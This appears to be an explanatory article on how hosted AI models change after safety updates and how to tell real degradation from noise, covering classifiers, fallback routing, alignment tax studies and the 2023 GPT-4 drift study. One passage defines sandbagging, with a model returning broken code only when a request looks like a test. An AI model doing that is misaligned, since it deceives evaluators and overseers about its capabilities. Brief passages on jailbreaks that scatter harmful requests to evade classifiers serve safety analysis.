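# How AI Labs Could Prove Whether a Safety Update Weakened a Model

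## What can change in a hosted model, and what counts as evidence

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its developer or a partner cloud company controls. Users send it text over the internet and read its replies, but they never hold a copy of the model. The developer can therefore change what users receive from one day to the next. Developers do this to fix faults, save computing power, adjust tone or prevent misuse. A safety update is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour.

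After safety updates, users often report that the model has become worse at work unrelated to safety, and some conclude that the company secretly weakened, or "nerfed", it. Companies usually deny this. The model's answers depend on several components, though both sides tend to talk as if it were a single thing. Most of these components can change while the others stay the same, so a denial can be true of one component and false of another.

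Here, degradation means any drop in the quality of what users receive, whatever the cause. Suppression means degradation that the developer causes deliberately, whether or not it tells anyone. Users can sometimes demonstrate degradation, but suppression is much harder to demonstrate, and a company that has done nothing wrong finds it hard to rule out.

### From request to answer

The weights are the central part of the system. They are billions of numbers, set by training, that the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. A fixed set of weights is called a snapshot and usually has a dated name. Safety training changes these same weights. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further, for instance on examples of declining to help with a cyberattack. This training doesn't create a separate part that can be switched off later, and a developer that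 wants to add more safety training to a released model has to produce new weights.

The system prompt is a block of instructions that the service places before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps for its Claude models use one in every conversation, and the company revises it from time to time. The revisions do not affect the API, which programmers use to send requests directly. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

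The effort setting decides how much computation a model spends reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, lists five levels from low to max, and the chosen level affects everything the model writes, including tool calls. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, so a programmer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level drops from high to medium. The guide describes "some reduction in capability" at lower settings. Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users says that lower effort leaves the model's capabilities in place but gives it less time to plan, explore options and check its work. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first concerns the model's answers and the second its weights, but a user who compares last month's answers with today's can't see the weights.

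Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen a hosted model's requests and answers and block those they flag as risky. They sometimes block harmless requests, and some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

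With fallback, the system hands a blocked request to a different model, usually a less capable one, instead of refusing it. Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to notify users when this happened. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how this works for programmers who turn the feature on. The response names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model handed over to the other. For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the substitute, so one flagged question can lower the quality of the answers to many unflagged ones. Those later responses still name the substitute but carry no handover marker. The guide also lists the policy areas that can trigger a block. One of them, help with developing competing AI models, is restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms, and a user blocked for that reason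 may well blame a safety update.

The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools. In a coding assistant, it controls which files the model can open and how much of the earlier conversation is included in the model's input. If the harness drops half the conversation, the model can seem much less intelligent even though its weights haven't changed.

The hardware and software that carry out a model's arithmetic can change its scores even when its weights stay the same. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). They kept the weights and questions fixed and had the models always pick the most probable next word, which in theory gives the same answer every time. Yet the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter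 reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how the work is spread over the chips. In one of the paper's examples, the model put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% under one configuration, while under another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once a single word differs, the rest of a long chain of reasoning can be completely different. With 32-bit arithmetic the variation on AIME'24 almost disappeared, but services commonly run at 16 bits or fewer because it is cheaper. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports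 different outputs on identical hardware after switching only between two 16-bit number formats. These differences don't make a model worse on average, but they mean that a changed answer doesn't prove the weights changed, even when the question is repeated with the randomness turned off.

### What a fixed model name covers

Programmers who want stability request a model by an exact name, or model ID. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* contains the most explicit promise about what such an ID covers. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID, and to release any new version under a new one. The promise excludes the serving infrastructure, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic says that if behaviour shifts on a previously stable ID,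 an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

Under Anthropic's promise, new safety training requires a new model ID because it changes the weights, but a stricter classifier does not. Anthropic can therefore keep its promise while a customer who has requested the same ID for months starts to get new refusals.

Who controls the remaining layers depends on how a person accesses the model. A programmer using the API can keep them constant by setting the effort level explicitly, writing the system prompt and building the harness. In an app, the company controls them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 to these layers and reported that the API was unaffected.

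Other companies make the distinction less sharply. Google tells programmers that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also offers aliases, which are names ending in "latest" that it points to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's aliases work similarly. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name gpt-5.6 pointed to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Menu names in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product, have been even less fixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026 that changed its tone and phrasing but not its name. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28 did the same in both ChatGPT and the API.

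OpenAI explained in 2023 why it uses fixed names, in a passage that a user later quoted in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Even when a new version improves on most measures, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and customers with such tasks can stay on the old one. An ordinary upgrade can therefore make a model worse for someone's work even if nobody meant to suppress anything.

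All these commitments share a weakness. The customer receives only a model name, in a line of text that the company writes, and has to trust that the weights behind that name are the same as last month's.

### The claims inside "nerfed"

When someone reports that a company has nerfed a model, the complaint can mean at least four things.

- The weights can do less. The model has lost knowledge or skill, and no instruction or setting will bring it back.
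- The model refuses more. It could do the task, but either its training or a classifier stops it.
- Another model answers. The request goes to a different and usually weaker system.
- Less computation is spent. The same weights answer with less reasoning.

Each can be deliberate or accidental, and the company may or may not disclose it. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| Claim | Deliberate, disclosed | Deliberate, hidden | Accidental, disclosed | Accidental, hidden |
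|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights can do less | A lab trains detailed virology out of its model and announces it | A lab does this and describes the release as "a friendlier tone" | Safety training hurts chemistry scores, and the release notes give the loss | Safety training hurts chemistry scores, and nobody at the lab retests chemistry |
| The model refuses more | A lab announces a stricter cybersecurity classifier | A lab widens the classifier overnight and tells no one | A faulty classifier blocks questions about pickling vegetables, and the lab posts a notice | The pickling fault runs for months without the lab noticing |
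| Another model answers | An app shows a banner when an older model takes over | Flagged users get the older model under the new one's name | A router bug sends a tenth of traffic to a small model, and the lab publishes an account | The lab finds the router bug, repairs it and keeps quiet |
| Less computation is spent | A lab lowers the default effort and shows a message on start-up | A lab lowers effort at busy hours and denies it | A wrong setting halves reasoning time, and the lab reports it | The wrong setting stays in place, and users blame themselves |

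The "accidental, hidden" category includes both a company that has not noticed a fault and one that has noticed it but said nothing. Only the second company is concealing the fault, but the two cases look the same from outside.

A real episode can fall into more than one cell. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings in ChatGPT, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. OpenAI says the same update also unintentionally lowered the Extended setting, which people choose for harder questions. It restored Extended on February 4, a day after making another small cut to Standard. The entry describing these changes is dated February 4, so Extended users had apparently spent more than three weeks with less reasoning than they had selected. Somebody who complained in January would have been right about the degradation.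 But if the company's account is accurate, they would have been wrong to guess that OpenAI meant to weaken Extended, or that safety was the motive for the change at any setting.

Labs also substitute models for both capacity and safety reasons. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking would get GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, to share out capacity. In October 2025, it described a router that, for safety, moved conversations showing signs of acute distress to particular models. A user who notices a different style of answer cannot easily tell which kind of routing has taken place. The source of a refusal can also be hard to identify, because a classifier's block and the model's own refusal carry the same label. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* directs programmers to a separate field that shows which classifier intervened. A lab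 that wanted to hide its suppression would choose a method that leaves no such trace. Claude Fable 5's hidden limits show why visible fallbacks are not enough to rule out suppression.

Suppression by a lab is also different from sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines sandbagging as a model deliberately suppressing or concealing its capabilities when tested for dangerous abilities, so that it appears less capable than it is. For example, a model might return broken code whenever a request looks like a cybersecurity exam, but working code when a customer asks for the same thing. An outside tester would record a poor score, even though the developer had suppressed nothing and could honestly deny doing so. Comparing test results with ordinary use helps distinguish the two, because sandbagging lowers performance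 only in tests, whereas a lab hiding suppression would want to keep test results high and confine the loss to ordinary use.

### Benchmarks, chance and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Running one before and after an update is the obvious way to look for degradation, but it must be clear what the score measures. An underlying score measures the model alone, with safeguard classifiers off or blocked tasks left out. An as-served score measures the whole product as users meet it, including refusals and fallbacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, share one underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers that can decline requests. On a set of security tasks, both should therefore get the same underlying score, but Fable 5 should get a much lower as-served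 score. This is why a model can be as capable as before even though the product has become worse at a user's job.

Scores also vary by chance, since most services pick words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results for three identical runs of each test. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark of only 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

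Results on single tasks vary far more between runs than average scores do. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark on operating particle-physics software, had ten model set-ups attempt the same tasks five times each. Of the 280 pairings of set-up and task, 49 changed between pass and fail at least once, while the average score of a typical set-up shifted by little more than one percentage point. This matters for users' complaints because an unchanged model will fairly often fail on a prompt that worked last week, and a person who sends dozens of prompts a day will see this regularly.

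Rerunning a benchmark removes only some of the uncertainty in its results, because the benchmark is a sample of possible tasks. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems and found that 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Extra runs could reduce the uncertainty by at most 23%; the rest came from the choice of problems. Benchmarks can also miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared models with quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and found scores so close that a tester could hardly tell the original from the quantized version.

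Any before-and-after test can show a drop that didn't occur or miss one that did. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful test must at least control the rate of false drops. They set that rate at 5%, which they note is only a convention.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is usually the most detailed public record of what the model could do at release. One card can cover several products. For example, in June 2025 OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that reasons for longer. It referred readers to the existing o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same.

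### What makes evidence verifiable

Whether a statement or test result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be if the suspicion were true, compared with if it were false. In this dispute, evidence is verifiable if a lab that had suppressed its model could not easily produce it. Even accurate, detailed evidence that is offered sincerely can fail this standard.

Suppose users suspect suppression in 1,000 safety updates and are right about 10% of them. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Then 100 of the updates involve suppression and 900 do not.

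If 100 of 1,000 labs had suppressed their models, and those labs denied it 95% of the time while the other 900 always denied it, there would be 95 false denials and 900 true ones. Suppression would have occurred in 95 of the 995 cases with a denial, so a denial would lower the probability of suppression only slightly, from 10% to 9.5%.

Now suppose an outside group retests the model and finds no drop. The group misses suppression 20% of the time when it has occurred and correctly finds nothing 95% of the time when it hasn't. Starting again from the original 10% probability of suppression, 1,000 such cases would include 20 missed cases and 855 correct all-clears. The probability of suppression therefore falls to 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

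In symbols, where *S* stands for suppression and *E* for the evidence, both results come from Bayes' rule:

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*E* | *S*) × P(*S*) ÷ [P(*E* | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*E* | not *S*) × P(not *S*)]

How far a piece of evidence *E* should shift the probability of *S* depends on the ratio of P(*E* | *S*) to P(*E* | not *S*). A ratio of 1 changes nothing. The ratio is 0.95 for the denial and about 0.21 for the retest. Anthropic's sentence "We never intentionally degrade our models" may be true, but it is weak evidence because a company that did intentionally degrade its models would have every reason to write the same sentence. The model name returned with each response is weak evidence for the same reason when deliberate concealment is suspected, although it is good enough for spotting a disclosed fallback.

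The same arithmetic applies to complaints. If a wave of them follows 90% of the updates that involve suppression and 80% of those that do not, then a wave raises the probability of suppression from 10% to about 11%. The 80% figure is a guess, but a high one seems reasonable because unchanged models often fail at tasks they have passed before. A complaint is stronger evidence when it is less likely to arise by chance, for example when it includes saved prompts, dates, settings and repeated runs from before the update.

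The retest is strong evidence because a clean result has only a 20% chance under suppression, but that chance could rise if the lab can tell a test from ordinary traffic. For example, a lab that recognised the testers' account could serve them the full model and everyone else the weakened one. If this raised the chance to 80%, a clean result would lower the probability of suppression only to 8.6%, not much further than a denial would.

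With the original inputs, a retest that finds a drop raises the suspicion of suppression to 64%. Those inputs assume that only 5% of innocent updates show a drop. If faults and side effects bring that share up to 20%, the same finding supports a suspicion of only about 31%. A benchmark can establish that quality fell, but to learn whether anyone intended it, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the lab's internal records of what it changed and why.

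## What safety measures do to measured capability

How much a safety update reduces a model's quality depends largely on where the developer makes the change. Safety training alters the weights, so in principle it can make the model worse at anything. A safeguard classifier leaves the weights unchanged and reduces quality through the requests it blocks. Researchers have measured both effects, but they have studied training mostly on small open models and classifiers mostly at one company.

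### Safety training and the alignment tax

Researchers call the capability a model loses in safety training the alignment tax, or the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. The term spread with OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The new model followed instructions much better than GPT-3 but did worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into RLHF.

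Lin and colleagues later found similar losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Model merging, which blends the weights from before and after the training, was the best remedy in their tests, but a small loss remained.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, by contrast, found little change in exam scores after RLHF. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards, though a gain in one subject could have offset a loss in another. The report also found that before RLHF, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched how often those answers were right. They matched much less well afterwards, a loss that exam scores don't measure. Neither OpenAI result isolates the effect of safety training, because RLHF also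 teaches a model to be helpful and to follow instructions.

The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters each, which other teams had built from the same base model. They trained each model further on two separate sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through each set five times. In the first set, DirectRefusal, a short, fixed piece of reasoning precedes a flat refusal. The second, a sample from the SafeChain dataset, contains long chains of reasoning. They measured safety by putting 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and having another AI model count the harmful answers. They measured reasoning with two mathematics benchmarks, AIME24 and MATH500, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science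 questions.

The table gives their results for the main model, s1.1-32B, in percentages.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

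DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse than the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length. The training took ten minutes on eight high-end chips. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful answers.

The ten-point fall on AIME24 is less certain than the 4.2-point fall on MATH500. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a ten-point fall means three more wrong answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that changing the hardware set-up alone can move a model's score on that test by about as much. The fall on MATH500 is 21 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance.

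For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report reasoning scores on GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this drop was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the text resembled the model's own writing. The other model, LIMO32B, lost 8.1 points after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so this doesn't look like a trade of reasoning for safety. Some of the damage may come from further training on unfamiliar text, whatever its subject. A control run on 1,000 harmless examples would help separate that effect from the effect of the safety content. The SafeChain team had reported that training on its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

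These experiments used a much cruder method than a large developer would. The extra training used only safety examples, whereas DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage that trains for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The 30.9-point loss is therefore better evidence of what careless safety training can do than of what a commercial update is likely to do.

Work from 2026 accepts that the loss is real and tries to engineer it away. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a difference:

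Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model's weights just before safety training, θ is its weights just after, and *J* is its score on reasoning tasks. A negative Δ is the tax, and if Δ is zero or above there is none. The 2025 survey instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which seems to conflict with GPT-4's exam averages. The method in *SAVeR²* first teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that pass verifiable checks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance between safety and reasoning. That finding seems to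 conflict with the DirectRefusal result, and researchers have not yet settled what causes the loss.

For a hosted model, only the developer can calculate Δ, because nobody else has θ₀. Comparing one public release with the next is a poor substitute, since developers change many things between releases. Anthropic had most of what it needed for the calculation in June 2026, when it released the model behind Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. For its tests of dangerous biology, it used a "helpful-only" version of that model, with the safeguards that make it decline harmful requests removed. But according to a footnote in the two products' *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not directly compare this version with the final one, though it expected their abilities in risky areas to be broadly similar. Comparing them on ordinary tasks would have shown how much the safety training had reduced a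 leading commercial model's performance.

### How classifiers work and what they cost

A safeguard classifier is usually a language model retrained for a single job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds them. The team writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A helpful-only model then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The team then trains the classifiers on the resulting examples.

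One classifier reads the user's request. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, a second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there, so the user may receive only part of it.

The threshold largely determines how much harmless work is blocked. A low threshold stops more attacks but also more of this work. Anthropic's prototype, built to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. The team then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples, and the refusal rate under the same constitution fell to about 1.74%. A narrower system that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7%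 to the cost of running the model. In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, it blocked over 95% of attempts, while the model on its own blocked 14%.

The refusals behind these averages are unevenly distributed. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on ordinary chemistry exam questions, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of an easier set and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA. A research chemist asking questions like those in GPQA would have about one in four refused, while the same system would newly refuse only about one in 260 conversations across all users. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the small ones had learned too little chemistry to tell dangerous questions from difficult ones.

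*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through a long piece of code, or to have the model answer in riddles, so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. The new system judges the request and answer together. To save computation, it starts with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces internally as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and the system flagged 0.05% of them.

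Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the improvement. When they measured a previous-generation system themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. An intermediate design refused 0.036%, less than the final one, but it was easier to break and cost more to run. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the final system uses 3.5% as much as the previous generation. If that generation still added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, the final system adds less than 1%. Companies therefore have little financial reason to leave such classifiers out, and users can expect to encounter more of them.

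Trying to evade a classifier can make a model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of GPQA questions correctly when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks that break up the request and garble the answer. Somebody who disguises a harmless question to avoid a false positive may therefore get a much worse answer from the same weights.

### One model with and without its classifiers

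Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment. Fable 5's extra classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier language model development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic calculated Fable 5's benchmark scores with the classifiers and the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 switched on, so they are as-served scores, while those for Mythos 5 are generally underlying scores. The table compares both models with Opus 4.8, in percentages.

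| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General work** | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon (office and data tasks) | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
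| **Cybersecurity** | | | |
| CyberGym (reproducing a known flaw) | 83.8 | none published | 78.1 |
| OSS-Fuzz (finding a flaw and partly exploiting it) | 32.4 | none published | 18.2 |
| ExploitBench (stages of an attack completed) | 78 | none published | 40 |
| Firefox 147 (building a full working attack) | 88.4 | none published | 8.8 |

On four of the five general tests, the classifiers lowered scores by half a point or less. Gaps this small can mean little, as the Toolathlon results show. The two versions have the same average score on that test, but Mythos 5 solved more of the 108 tasks on all three attempts (63 to 60), while Fable 5 solved more at least once (74 to 72).

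Terminal-Bench is the exception, and Anthropic gives the likely reason. In 20.9% of attempts, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 finished the job. If the blocked tasks were typical ones, the combined score would follow from a weighted average:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable 5 actually scored 84.3, so the fallbacks seem to have lowered its score by more than the difference between the two models would suggest. If all of the missing 3.7 points came from the attempts that fell back, the success rate on those attempts dropped by nearly 18 points. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or a model that takes over halfway may do worse than one that starts from the beginning. Chance could also explain some of the drop. Whatever the causes, the average gap between two models is a poor guide to how much worse the results are for a user whose task falls back.

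Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 in the cybersecurity rows. It reasoned that the classifiers fire consistently on all these tests, so Opus 4.8 does the work and Fable 5's performance is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8". This inference is reasonable but not exact. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already worked on the attack before it was cut off. Fable 5's true score could therefore be somewhat higher than Opus 4.8's. It would still be far below Mythos 5's on the Firefox test, where Mythos 5 outscores Opus 4.8 by almost 80 points.

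The loss also affects work that most people wouldn't call cybersecurity. ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild an open-source program from its compiled form and its manual. Anthropic reported no separate result for Fable 5 because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. On LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, Fable 5 did worse than Mythos 5 because the biology classifiers flagged the images, though Anthropic gave no number. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.

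A change to the system prompt can also produce refusals, and in one Anthropic test it apparently mattered more than the classifiers did. Anthropic tested both products on a set of sensitive but harmless requests. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 refused 0.03% of them and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. With a near-final version of the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.49%. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers block, so the test probably didn't count those as refusals, but the prompt clearly made the product more cautious.

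Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 cannot show whether safety training weakened the model they share. Both versions went through the same safety training, so any capability it removed lowers their scores equally and does not appear in the difference. The same is true of their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes them as two configurations of one model.

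### Losses to expect after each kind of update

An update that changes a model's weights could weaken it in any subject, including ones unrelated to safety. Measured losses range from none in GPT-4's exam averages, through about 1 to 8 points in small reasoning models trained on SafeChain, to about 31 points with the crudest training data. A loss near the top of that range would be obvious on the first benchmark anyone ran, so a large developer is unlikely to release such a model by accident. A loss of two or three points is more plausible, because users would struggle to notice it and a developer that tested only a few subjects could miss it.

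If a developer changes only the classifiers, the loss of capability should be concentrated in the subjects they target, and most other users should see no change. Excluding the prototype, Anthropic's published refusal rates for all traffic range from under 0.1% to about 2%, but the rate reached 26% for advanced chemistry questions, and almost all of the new model's improvement at building software attacks disappeared. Fable 5's users could see only part of this pattern, because the model had its classifiers from the start and the public never had an unrestricted version to compare. A developer that added the same classifiers to a product already in use would take away abilities that some of its customers relied on.

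The pattern of complaints is therefore a clue to what changed. If security researchers and biologists complain while novelists and accountants do not, a classifier is the likely cause. A classifier is a poor explanation for worse results at everything, except when the fallback to a weaker model continues after the question that triggered it. For example, a biologist who asks about a virus and then about a spreadsheet may get the weaker model for both.

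## How rumours of weakened models start, and what investigations found

Users are usually the first to suspect that a model has become worse. The way people use and discuss these products can create that suspicion even when nothing has changed. But in two waves of complaints about Anthropic's products, in 2025 and 2026, users recognised a real decline before the company did.

### Why impressions mislead

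Even when a model hasn't changed, many users will have bad days by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of the jobs a programmer gives it, and the programmer gives it ten a day. At least half the jobs will fail on about 3% of days, and about half of programmers will have at least one such day in 22 working days. If 100,000 people use the product this way, roughly 3,300 of them will have a day that bad on any given day. They are much more likely to post about it than people who had a normal day, so forums receive a steady stream of sincere reports that the model has become much worse.

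People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the whole job, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job only 37%. A user who moves from small repairs to large projects will see the same model fail more often.

Users' expectations also rise. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* calls this habituation, in which abilities that once seemed magical become normal and the flaws start to stand out. When users complained about GPT-4, the independent developer Simon Willison (2023) similarly thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off than that the model had declined, though he also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

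Some users ask the model itself whether it has been weakened. According to Axios, the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude in April 2026. Claude's reply was that Anthropic had reduced Claude's default thinking but that talk of secret nerfing was overstated. A model has no memory of how it ran last month, so its answer can only be based on what people have written.

Complaints are still useful evidence. Customers use a product in far more ways than its developer's tests cover, and a fault that appears only in unusual conditions can affect thousands of them without changing a benchmark score. Their reports are most informative when many people describe the same new symptom starting at the same time. Habituation can make a model's mistakes more annoying, but it doesn't explain the stray characters that Claude's users saw in its answers in 2025.

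### The 2023 study of GPT-4

The first widely read test of such a rumour was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), of Stanford and Berkeley. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The first version, posted in July, tested the models on four kinds of task. Its most quoted result was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

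The revised version, from October, has eight tasks. The table gives most of its results for GPT-4, in percentages.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (a digit puzzle) | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 |
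| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6 | 82.4 |

GPT-4 got better by one of the two code rows and worse by the other. The June snapshot wrote better programs, but it wrapped them in formatting marks that the testing site couldn't run. A programmer reading the answers on a screen would have been better off with the June snapshot, but most of its answers would have failed if piped straight into other software.

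In the prime-number test, the prompt told the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, it mostly answered just yes or no, without the steps, and the average fell to about four characters. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of GPT-4's declines came from a weaker tendency to follow instructions.

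The best-known objection came within days of the first version. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in its first, very expensive round of training, while regular fine-tuning afterwards changes how it behaves. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". They thought neither version could really tell whether a number was prime.

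The revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, but the March version classified most primes and most composites correctly. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random from a range in which roughly 95% of composites have such a factor. A model that could do easy divisions but gave unfounded answers to hard ones would do well on the random set and badly on the filtered one. If that is right, the March snapshot had a modest skill at this task that the June snapshot did not show when asked in the same way.

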